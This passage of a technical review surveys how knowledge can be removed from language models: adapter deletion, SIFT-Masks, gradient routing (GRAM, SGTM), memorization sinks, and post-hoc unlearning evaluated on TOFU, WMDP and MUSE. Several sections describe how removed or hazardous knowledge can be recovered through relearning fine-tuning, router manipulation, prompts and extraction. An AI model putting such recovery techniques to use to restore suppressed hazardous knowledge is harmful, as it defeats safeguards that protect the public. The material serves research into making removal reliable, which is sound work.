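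Plain merging preserved little of what the models had learned, as with the adapters in the previous section. On TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, the merged model gave the right answers an average probability of 0.09. SIFT-Masks, the method Kuo and colleagues propose, raised this to 0.94. For each dataset, it stores a mask with one bit per weight that marks which parts of the merged update to use.

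Earlier masking methods compared each model with the merged one, so after a deletion the operator had to recalculate every mask by retraining on all the remaining data. SIFT-Masks avoids this by choosing a random sign for every weight before training starts. During training, it resets any change that goes against the weight's sign to zero. The mask marks the weights whose changes are not zero. For example, if the signs are +, − and +, and training would change three weights by 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, only the first change is kept and the mask is 1, 0, 0. Each mask depends only on the random signs and one dataset, so the other masks remain valid after a deletion.

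The masks may themselves hold much of the recovered knowledge. The TOFU experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the mask for a dataset of 20 questions and answers has up to 1.5 billion bits. A deletion must also include the mask. For 500 datasets, the masks take up about 16 times as much space as the model. The system also has to select the right mask, which is the same routing problem an adapter library has.

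Kuo and colleagues also tried rank-16 LoRA adapters for 2,500 Reddit users, where the task was to tell which forum a comment came from.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each user | 86% | 95 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3 GB |
| One adapter trained on all the data | 74% | 0.04 GB |
| Plain merger of all the adapters | 59% | 0.04 GB |

The separate adapters were the most accurate and are also the easiest to delete, since each is a file of about 38 megabytes that the operator can simply erase. All 2,500 would fit on an ordinary laptop's disk, so storage would be a good reason to merge them permanently only if the library or the adapters were much larger.

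## Does the knowledge leave with the adapter?

An adapter library supports an argument for removal that needs no experiment. The answer a user receives depends on the question and three components:

answer = g(question, W₀, ΔW₁, …, ΔW_K, R)

Here W₀ is the base model, ΔW₁ to ΔW_K are the adapters left in the library after the deletion, and R is the router. If the deleted data played no part in computing any of these, or anything else the operator computed from the documents, such as the boundaries between clusters, the answer can't depend on that data. Fleshman and colleagues rely on this argument when they guarantee that "removed documents will not contribute to later inferences". The argument is valid, so if the deleted data still affects the answers, at least one premise must be false.

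### What the base model has already read

The first premise fails if the base model learned the deleted material in pretraining. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed S3T on the assumption that deletion requests concern only the private data used for fine-tuning. That assumption is safe for a hospital's internal records, but not for the public web pages on which Fleshman and colleagues tested AdapterSwap, because some of those pages may have been in the base models' pretraining data. The high perplexity after removal suggests that the base models hadn't memorised most pages word for word, but they could still have learned many of the facts.

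A fine-tuned model can also repeat text that was only in its base model's training data. In *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?*, Borkar (2023) generated samples from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The samples included a real phone number, a Twitter handle and tracking numbers. None of these were in the articles, but Borkar found them on the web, the source of GPT-2's original training data. If an adapter had been trained on the articles instead, deleting it would have left all of these in the base model.

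Training on other text can even make such details easier to extract. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on text in which each e-mail address appeared exactly once. The model didn't output some of these addresses soon after training on them, but did after further training on text that contained similar names. When the researchers removed the overlapping text, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped appearing. They fine-tuned whole models rather than adapters, but the result suggests that an adapter trained on one John's letters could make the model output another John's address that the base model had memorized.

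### Copies in other clusters

A deletion request may name one document while parts of its text appear in many others. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a large training collection for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". They found matching passages in at least 147 documents, and matches of five words or more covered 94 per cent of the song. The texts that quote it include a Python file, a sandwich review, a newspaper report on a flash mob, and a programming answer that uses the lyrics as filler.

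A library sorted by subject would put these texts in its programming, news and food clusters. If 147 documents were assigned at random to 21 clusters, every cluster would almost certainly get at least one, and the operator would have to retrain the whole library to remove all 147. Some matches are not copies. For example, "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, overlaps with older texts because it quotes a poem from 1910.

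A model can still reproduce a passage after every exact copy is deleted from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish up to 40 per cent of them. For every such passage the researchers looked up, they found a near-duplicate in the training data.

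A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, reduced the figure to about 1 per cent. Much of what remained was predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen it before.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model can learn a text from damaged copies alone. They fine-tuned models on many copies of a text the models had never seen, with about half the tokens in each copy replaced at random. Even a model with 500 million parameters could then reproduce the original.

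An operator therefore needs to search every cluster for near-duplicates before deciding which adapters to retrain. The operator also has to judge what the request covers. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a developer to remove photographs of themselves. The request might extend to family photos that also show other people, or to pictures where the person is only in the background. A hospital has the same problem with a ward report that mentions one patient among thirty.

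### The router and generated text

A strict deletion also requires refitting AdapterSwap's router, which was trained on samples from every cluster. Otherwise the router keeps a summary of the deleted samples, including their average position, and those samples still affect where it places every other text. With Arrow, the operator only has to delete the adapter's stored direction along with the adapter.

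Tuning the router on public samples instead of private ones doesn't fully remove the private data's influence. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model that combines modules from different data owners. Its developers can tune the router on public texts that resemble each owner's private data, but they find these texts with a classifier trained to tell the private data from public text. The private data therefore still affects which samples the router is tuned on.

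A router's choices may also be evidence that a text was in the fine-tuning data, a possibility that *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studies.

Blocking an adapter in the router leaves its file in place. *GRIP* (2026) reports a similar problem in models with several expert networks in each layer. Standard unlearning methods tend to steer questions away from the expert that holds the knowledge but leave its weights intact, so anyone who can manipulate the router may recover the knowledge.

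Text that another model wrote is harder to trace. When a model writes questions about a document, as GPT-4.1 did for Back and colleagues, it can add facts from its own training. Questions about a vaccine paper might include details about the virus that aren't in the paper, and the vaccine adapter would learn them. Similarly, if the operator's own system wrote training material for other adapters while the deleted adapter was active, those adapters also depend on the deleted data.

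Generated text can also teach general skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another model's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove the influence of that reasoning. If the training made the model better at mathematics in general, a proper removal must also undo that improvement, so checking that the model no longer reproduces the original solutions would not be enough.

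### Removing a source or removing a topic

Suppose a newspaper withdraws its article about a factory fire, and the operator retrains the news adapter without it. The fire brigade's report is in another cluster and gives the date of the fire. If the newspaper asked only for the removal of its article, the system should still be able to give the date. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the deleted data can properly answer from other sources it is allowed to use. But if a court has ordered the system not to discuss the fire at all, giving the date is a failure, and the operator has to remove the whole topic rather than one source.

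A topic also includes facts that no single document states. If one text says that the fire broke out two days after an inspection, and another dates the inspection to 3 May, a capable model can work out that the fire broke out on 5 May. To prevent this, the operator would have to remove at least one of those texts, and the second doesn't mention the fire.

Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case in privacy. A developer removes one person's records and retrains the model, but keeps the records of similar people. A user then enters public details about the person, such as an address, and the model correctly infers a health condition. The developer has complied with the deletion request, but the person may feel no better protected. California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile.

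A topic's boundaries are also hard to define. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw the character because the training data includes personal photographs from places such as Disney World. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer who wanted to remove every trace of Spiderman might also remove comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

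A library is well suited to removing a source, because a list of documents defines what to remove. To remove a topic, the operator must find every cluster that teaches it and start from a base model that never learned it.

### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Even after a complete removal, a user can supply the missing material in the prompt. Language models can use it without further training, an ability called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that in-context learning can bring back removed knowledge even after exact unlearning. For example, the system can summarise a deleted document pasted into the prompt and answer questions about it. The remaining adapters may even help, as they did in the open-book test of Pulici and colleagues.

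A user doesn't always need the full text to restore what was removed. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has learned three definitions: a cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If the developer removes the definition of a tiger, a user can restore it in one sentence, because the model still knows about cats, size and stripes. Removing that knowledge too would damage what the model knows about zebras. The same difficulty arises with dangerous chemistry, because much of the underlying knowledge has legitimate uses.

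Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this works. It also concerns harmful or forbidden content rather than privacy. A user who can paste in a patient's record already has it, so the system doesn't reveal its contents. But a user who finds a text containing dangerous knowledge may need the model's help to understand or apply it. Removal still makes misuse harder, because the user has to find the right material first and may not know what is missing.

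Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. But a filter has to recognise what it blocks. As Bogen and colleagues observe, an operator may therefore have to keep some of the information that a person wanted deleted.

### Old versions and newly exposed data

Retraining can create privacy risks of its own. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that someone with access to a model from both before and after exact unlearning can recover more of the deleted data than someone with only the earlier version. Operators should therefore delete old adapters from backups as well, but they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

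Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. Borkar fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on text with 6,523 e-mail addresses and extracted 44 of them. After removing those 44 and fine-tuning the model again, Borkar extracted 20 others.

Borkar and colleagues later found the same effect in GPT-2-XL, where new addresses appeared over several rounds of removal. Models retrained after a removal output more new addresses than models retrained on unchanged data, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the effect. The original model had nearly memorised the new addresses.

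In a library, this effect should be limited to the cluster the operator retrains. Deleting a whole adapter avoids it because deletion requires no retraining.

### How to test a removal

The best comparison is still a model that never trained on the deleted data. If training one is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute, such as a smaller retraining experiment or the last version saved before the data was added. For data that entered only through adapters, an operator can always use the base model with every adapter switched off as that earlier version.

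The tester first writes questions about the removed material. If the operator removed only a source, the questions should cover facts found only in that source. Each question needs several wordings, because a model that fails on the original wording may still answer a paraphrase or a translation. The tester then puts the questions to the library after the deletion, to the base model alone and, if possible, to a model that never trained on the topic. Testing each remaining adapter separately also helps, because the router may not pick the one that contains a copy of the material.

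Suppose the questions are multiple choice with four options. The model that never saw the topic answers 26 per cent correctly, which is close to chance. The base model scores 38 per cent without adapters and 47 per cent with the library. If the two base models are otherwise alike, the 12-point difference between them comes from pretraining on the topic, and deleting adapters from the library cannot remove it.

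The other 9 points arise when the remaining adapters are active. One of them may contain a copy of the knowledge, or may make the base model's own knowledge easier to reach. To find out which, the tester can train new adapters on the same clusters, starting from the model that never saw the topic. If the 9 points disappear, the knowledge was probably in the original base model.

A very low score doesn't prove that the removal worked, because the system may be refusing to answer. After the questions, the tester should run a relearning test, which trains each system on the same small sample of the removed material. All the systems may improve a little, if only because they learn the style of the questions, so the tester should check whether the library improves faster than the model that never saw the topic.

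*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that suppressed text can return after fine-tuning on material that resembles it only in form. The tester should therefore repeat the relearning test with texts that have the same sentence patterns as the suppressed text but say nothing about the topic. These texts can't teach the missing facts, so if the library improves more than the comparison model, the facts were probably still in the system.

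## Can the shared model be trained without learning the topic?

Deleting an adapter can't remove what the base model learned in pretraining, so developers have to keep the topic out of the shared weights during training. They can filter the topic's texts out of the base model's training data and teach the topic to an adapter afterwards. Or they can train the shared weights and the removable parts together, and control which texts change which weights.

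### Filtering the base model

In one experiment, Roland and colleagues sorted their texts into general material and a few specialist domains. They trained a base model on the general material alone, froze it, and trained one LoRA adapter per domain. They also mixed general text into the adapters' training, a technique called rehearsal that helps preserve the model's other abilities.

Deleting an adapter removes its topic completely if the filter catches everything on that topic, but filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a classifier for hazardous biology that misses 2 per cent of the hazardous documents. Using it would also remove more than 8 per cent of the training data, and only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Labels for whole documents also miss single passages, such as a few paragraphs of virology in a history of an epidemic.

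An adapter may also be too small for a topic with billions of tokens. *FlexOlmo* describes a model with much larger removable parts, built for organisations that can't share their data. The developers first trained a public model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then copies the model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy, called an expert, on 50 billion tokens of its own. The public model stays frozen but runs alongside the expert during this training. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts are easier to combine later. A model with four experts averaged 46.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 38.8 without this coordinated training.

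The full model has one public expert and seven others, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit. A router picks four of the eight experts for each token. Each added expert has about 4.3 billion weights, about 27 times as many as a rank-64 adapter for Llama-2-7B. The model averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models.

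When the developers left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. They had used a classifier to remove news articles from the public web text, so the public model was still trained on any articles the classifier missed.

An owner who shares an expert also slightly risks exposing the data. The developers gave their models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations of each. The public model, which had not been trained on these documents, produced a near-copy for 0.1 per cent of them, FlexOlmo for 0.7 per cent, and a model trained only to add mathematics to the public model for 1.6 per cent.

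### Experts that share other layers

DEMix trains the removable experts and the shared weights together. Each text updates the feed-forward expert for its own domain, while texts from all eight domains update the attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens).

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much these shared weights retain by switching off one expert at a time. They compared the result with a model retrained from scratch with old books replacing that domain in the training data. The table gives perplexity on text from the removed domain.

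| Removed domain | Expert on | Expert off | Retrained without the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| RealNews articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Switching off the medical expert removed only about two thirds of the improvement from training on medical papers. The rest presumably stayed in the shared weights. For the news articles, perplexity rose above the retrained model's, but this doesn't prove that the removal was complete, because the remaining experts may suit news badly, which would hide any knowledge left in the shared layers.

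DEMix can also add an expert later without changing the others. The new expert starts as a copy of the most similar existing one, so the expert for COVID-19 papers started as a copy of the medical expert. An operator who later needed to remove the medical papers would have to delete or retrain both experts.

### Steering the gradients

When a model trains on a text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) multiplies parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the text's label. A mask value of 0 blocks the update, and a value of 1 lets it through. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction, so the mask affects only which weights the training program updates.

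In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single position in its internal representation. After training, that position was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not confined what the model learned from those words. They call this effect absorption, meaning that once part of a network specialises in a subject, it also picks up related material that nobody labelled.

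Absorption could make up for missing labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and routed the stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, which they then deleted. When they had labelled only some of these stories, deleting the neurons removed the topic better than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data.

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is a stricter version. It sets aside a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons for the unwanted topic and treats each text according to its label:

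| Label | Weights used for prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | all | only the topic's own |
| General | all except the topic's own | all except the topic's own |
| None | all | all |

After training, the developer sets the topic's weights to zero. SGTM's creators tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic. They compared it with a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At a given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. The weak filter leaves in all the biology in medical articles, whereas SGTM can direct some of it to the weights that will be set to zero. SGTM needed 5 to 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

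In a relearning test, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to reach the biology performance of an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed only 50. Some of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general performance. A weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same general performance as SGTM, relearned at about the same rate.

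They also measured how much knowledge leaks into the shared weights. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked, compared with 100 per cent for a filter that misses the same text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But a topic such as virology overlaps with the rest of biology far more than Spanish overlaps with English.

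### GRAM's training rule

Roland and colleagues call their own method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds small modules to each feed-forward layer, one for every specialist domain:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₁ the large core part that is always on, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training follows two rules:

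1. For a batch of general text, the model uses its core. With probability p_cr, it also switches on one module chosen at random. Training updates everything that is on.
2. For a batch from domain i, the model uses its core and module i. Training always updates module i, but updates the core only with probability p_as.

The core here includes the attention layers and embeddings. In the main experiment p_as was 0.5, so half of the virology batches changed the core as well as the virology module. A GRAM model without its virology module therefore doesn't meet the standard of exact unlearning. Even with p_as at zero, the virology module would sometimes be on during general batches and influence how the core changed. An adapter on a properly filtered base model avoids both problems.

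### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues don't report perplexity directly, because a given difference can be large in one domain and small in another. They ask how long an ordinary model, trained on all the data, would take to reach the same performance. They record this baseline's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, throughout its training and fit a curve to it:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted for each domain. The compute ratio of a model is then

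compute ratio = (step at which the curve reaches the model's loss) / (step at which it reaches the baseline's final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module has the same loss on virology papers as the baseline had at step 6,000. The model's compute ratio on virology is then 0.6. The ratio should be near 1 for general text and for domains the model should keep, and low for domains it should lose.

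The ratio for a removed domain doesn't fall to zero, because general text also teaches a model much of what it needs to predict virology papers. The right comparison is therefore with the ratio of a filtered model. The ratio can also make small differences in loss look large. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were zero, a model with a ratio of 0.6 would have a loss only 5 per cent higher than the baseline's.

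Roland and colleagues first trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories and treated four of the 48 subjects as removable. The table gives compute ratios, and its last column shows the result of a relearning test. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after training.

| Method | Other stories | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
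| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came closest to filtering. LoRA's lower scores on removed subjects don't necessarily mean better removal, because its models were also worse on other stories. DEMix did badly throughout because it has no large shared feed-forward part, so an expert for a rare subject has to learn basic language from very little text.

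Choosing p_as involves a trade-off. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for kept subjects from 0.88 to 1.04, but also increased the ratio for removed subjects from 0.69 to 0.89.

### GRAM and LoRA on specialist knowledge

The main test used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, and on about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general papers made the comparison fairer, since a model that had never seen a scientific paper might do badly on virology papers just because of their format.

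GRAM and LoRA on a filtered base both matched data filtering on general text, on the domains that were kept and on the domains that were removed. They also resisted relearning of the removed domains about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning restored most of what MaxEnt had removed. Filtering needed five full training runs to produce a general model and one model for each domain, while GRAM and LoRA each needed about as much computation as one run.

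In the relearning test, an attacker had only about half a million tokens per domain. Roland and colleagues expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models. They also note that the experiment suited LoRA because there was little specialist text and the models saw it only once.

A smaller experiment swapped the module types, using low-rank matrices for GRAM's modules and small feed-forward modules in place of the LoRA adapters. The results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the type of module. In principle, a developer could therefore keep the LoRA format and train the adapters together with the base model by GRAM's rules.

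GRAM did better than LoRA when several domain modules were active at once. With all four on, a GRAM model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although GRAM, like the LoRA adapters, had never been trained with all four on. Summing the four LoRA adapters made performance worse in every domain, consistent with the earlier results on interference. Switching on random GRAM modules during general batches may train them not to disturb text from outside their domain, but Roland and colleagues say they don't yet have a clear explanation.

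They then removed the labels from half of the training data and trained models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text, which meant training the base model on unlabelled virology papers. For GRAM, they switched on and updated the core and all four modules for every unlabelled batch.

| Method | General text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
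| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | similar to the others | 0.85 |

GRAM removed far more of the specialist knowledge, with only a small loss on general text. Absorption is the likely reason, since the labelled half of the virology papers had already made the virology module the natural place to learn from the other half. However, the researchers tested only models with all four modules deleted, so the result doesn't show whether the unlabelled virology ended up in the virology module or was spread over all four. An operator needs to know this to remove one topic and keep the rest.

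The missing labels were also random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may not resemble the labelled ones closely enough for absorption to work. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues list label errors of this kind as an open question in their summary of the research.

### Does the separation hold in larger models?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and used more training data for larger models. They tested models that kept virology but not the other three domains. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and for all three methods the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so random variation could affect those results.

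At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches. At smaller sizes, they had shown the model extra specialist text to make up for a flaw in the old procedure, and they didn't reduce the amount of extra text when they fixed the flaw.

Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed domains in absolute terms. The ratios fall because larger models are further behind a baseline of the same size. The test also accounts for part of their greater resistance to relearning. The fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew, so its share of a domain's original text fell from about 22 per cent for the smallest model to 0.2 per cent for the largest.

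With the children's stories, removal also became slightly less effective as the number of removable subjects rose from 4 to 20. A developer who wants to be able to delete any one of a million documents can't give each its own module.

### A mask for every source

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first showed two problems with strict gradient masking. They trained a model on stories, some repeated many times, and let the repeated stories update only one group of neurons and the other stories update only a second group. The model predicted new stories less well than an ordinary model did, because no neurons learned from all the data. Deleting the neurons for the repeated stories made its predictions even worse, because the other neurons had always been active alongside them and had come to depend on them.

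In their alternative, every text updates a set of shared neurons. Each text also switches on its own selection of extra neurons, called sinks, which stay off for most other texts. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones. The models did not get worse at predicting new stories.

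The same researchers later extended the method to whole sources in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), which calls the resulting models NULLs. Each layer of their Wikipedia model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. An article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 of these sinks, so the article always uses the same 100. There are about 10²³² possible selections, so six million articles can each have their own.

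Training sorts facts between the sinks and the shared neurons without an explicit rule. Suppose only one article mentions that a certain bridge opened in 1931. When the model trains on this article, both the shared neurons and the article's sinks start to learn the date. Training on all the other articles then disturbs what the shared neurons learned. It disturbs the sinks much less, because each is on for only one article in 80, so they keep more of the date. Once the sinks predict the date well, the error is small and the shared neurons learn little more from it, while other articles continue to erode what they had learned. A fact that appears in many articles is stored mainly in the shared neurons, because they are on every time it appears, while the sinks that are on vary between articles.

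Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and wrote fill-in-the-blank questions about its articles. They compared the probability the model assigned to the correct answer with the average it assigned to plausible wrong ones. To simulate deleting an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model lost most of the facts found only in the deleted article but kept those also found in other articles. A model retrained without the article could also predict the unique facts that remained, presumably from related material. Two post-hoc methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the facts unique to the article.

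A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source, alongside web text divided into 5,000 clusters. With the books' sinks off, the model matched one that had never trained on the books, as measured by loss on their text and performance on questions about the story. Prompts optimised to extract passages worked no better on it than on the model that had never seen the books. The two models also improved at the same rate in a relearning test, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the removal achieved by a post-hoc method. Both models had trained on the same web text, which may include reviews or discussions of the books, so the experiment tested removal of the books themselves and not of everything about Harry Potter.

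The isolation is only approximate. Every article changes the shared neurons at least a little, and two articles have 1.25 sinks in common on average (100 × 100/8,000). When the researchers made the pool smaller, selections overlapped more, and deleting an article left slightly more of it in the model than retraining without it would.

Overlap also makes permanent deletion difficult. An operator can erase an article for good by setting its 100 sinks to zero, but about 75,000 other articles use each of those sinks. After k such deletions, the expected share of the pool that still works is

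(1 − 1/80)ᵏ

which falls to half after 55 deletions. The operator can avoid this damage by never switching on the deleted article's selection, but then the weights stay in the model. Anyone who obtains the model and its masking program can enter the article's title and switch the knowledge back on.

NULLs also need a router. In the knowledge tests, the researchers specified which article each question came from. In ordinary use, the system would have to choose among six million selections of sinks. Routing already lowers the accuracy of small adapter libraries, and it would be much harder at this scale.

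### Decisions that come before training

Before the most expensive stage of training begins, a developer who trains the parts together has to decide what may need to be removed later. If the data is divided into sources by publisher, the developer can remove a publisher but not one of its authors. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match a predefined source. An adapter library is more flexible because the operator can divide the data differently and retrain the adapters without changing the base model.

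Even a well-chosen division can't cleanly separate a topic from knowledge the model needs, such as virology from general biology.

The separation may also not survive later training. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions, and this can change all its weights. If the examples include questions about viruses and the virology module is on, some virology knowledge could move into the core. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues tested this. With a filtered base model, the developer could finish the instruction training before adding the adapters, but would have to filter the instruction data as well.

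The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial models, and Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied it to its production models. They measured only how well their models predict text. Removing a virology module makes a model worse at predicting virology papers, but they have not tested whether the model could still help someone plan a laboratory experiment.

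## How does this compare with unlearning after training?

Post-hoc unlearning requires none of these early decisions because it starts from a finished model. The developer supplies a forget set of unwanted material and usually a retain set of texts the model should handle as before.

### Four training objectives

Gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the unwanted text, minimises

loss = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

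over the forget set. This loss has no lower limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero, so training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text. Lizzo and Heck call the method notoriously unstable and note that it often damages unrelated abilities. A common correction, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set)

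Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. If p is the probability the model now gives a forget text and p₀ the probability the original model gave it, NPO minimises

loss = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a constant. Each training step is then a gradient ascent step multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1. With β at 0.1, w falls to 0.02 once the text has become 10²⁰ times less likely. In a passage of 100 tokens, each token only has to become 1.6 times less likely on average for that to happen. As β approaches zero, w stays near 1 and NPO approaches plain gradient ascent.

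Entropy maximisation trains the model to be undecided. At each position in a forget text it maximises

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

over all tokens v in the vocabulary. H is highest when every token is equally likely, so this objective has a natural end point. MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues compared with GRAM, is a method of this kind.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the network's internal activations instead of its predictions. It minimises

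loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ the same activation in the original model, u a random direction and c a fixed length. On forget texts, the later layers then receive something close to noise.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Researchers usually test these methods on one of three benchmarks. TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions each. A model learns all of them through fine-tuning and then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the experimenter can fine-tune a second model without the ones to be forgotten and compare the two models. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test of whether their outputs differ. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of one.

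WMDP has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with four options each. After successful unlearning, a model should score about 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, and do as well as before on the general test MMLU. MUSE rates a method on six criteria, including privacy leakage and whether it can handle repeated unlearning requests.

All three benchmarks mostly test isolated facts. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) found that questions about why something is so make up 1.2 per cent of TOFU, 0.5 per cent of MUSE and 1.2 per cent of the cybersecurity part of WMDP. A method could fail all of these questions without a visible effect on its score.

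### What else the model loses

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to Zephyr-7B in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. The first two columns of numbers show accuracy in per cent, and the WMDP score is the average of its biology and cybersecurity parts. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show what share of each score's margin above random guessing remained.

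| Method | WMDP | MMLU | Hazardous knowledge left | General knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5 | 60.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.5 | 24.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 25.6 | 27.1 | 2% | 6% |
| Entropy maximisation with retain training | 26.9 | 32.2 | 6% | 20% |
| RMU | 35.6 | 42.4 | 36% | 49% |
| NPO | 41.2 | 44.0 | 55% | 53% |

Gradient ascent reached the ideal WMDP score because the resulting model could no longer answer anything. NPO removed nearly equal proportions of general and hazardous knowledge. But the damage depends on the model. On the larger Yi-34B, RMU reduced biology accuracy from 75.3 to 51.2 per cent, but MMLU accuracy only from 72.6 to 70.6 per cent.

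Some of this damage may be unavoidable in a densely trained model. Ghosal and colleagues found that memorised natural text becomes entangled with general language ability, which was one of their reasons for separating the two during training.

### How the knowledge comes back

A low score doesn't show whether a method has removed a fact or only hidden it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal in terms of the weights. For example, if a method removes the year the World Health Organization was founded, the finished weights would be the same, apart from random variation, if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

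To approximate this, they collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and split them into five parts. They applied unlearning to all five parts, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. The retraining can't teach the model the facts in the fifth part, but it can undo a general tendency not to output them.

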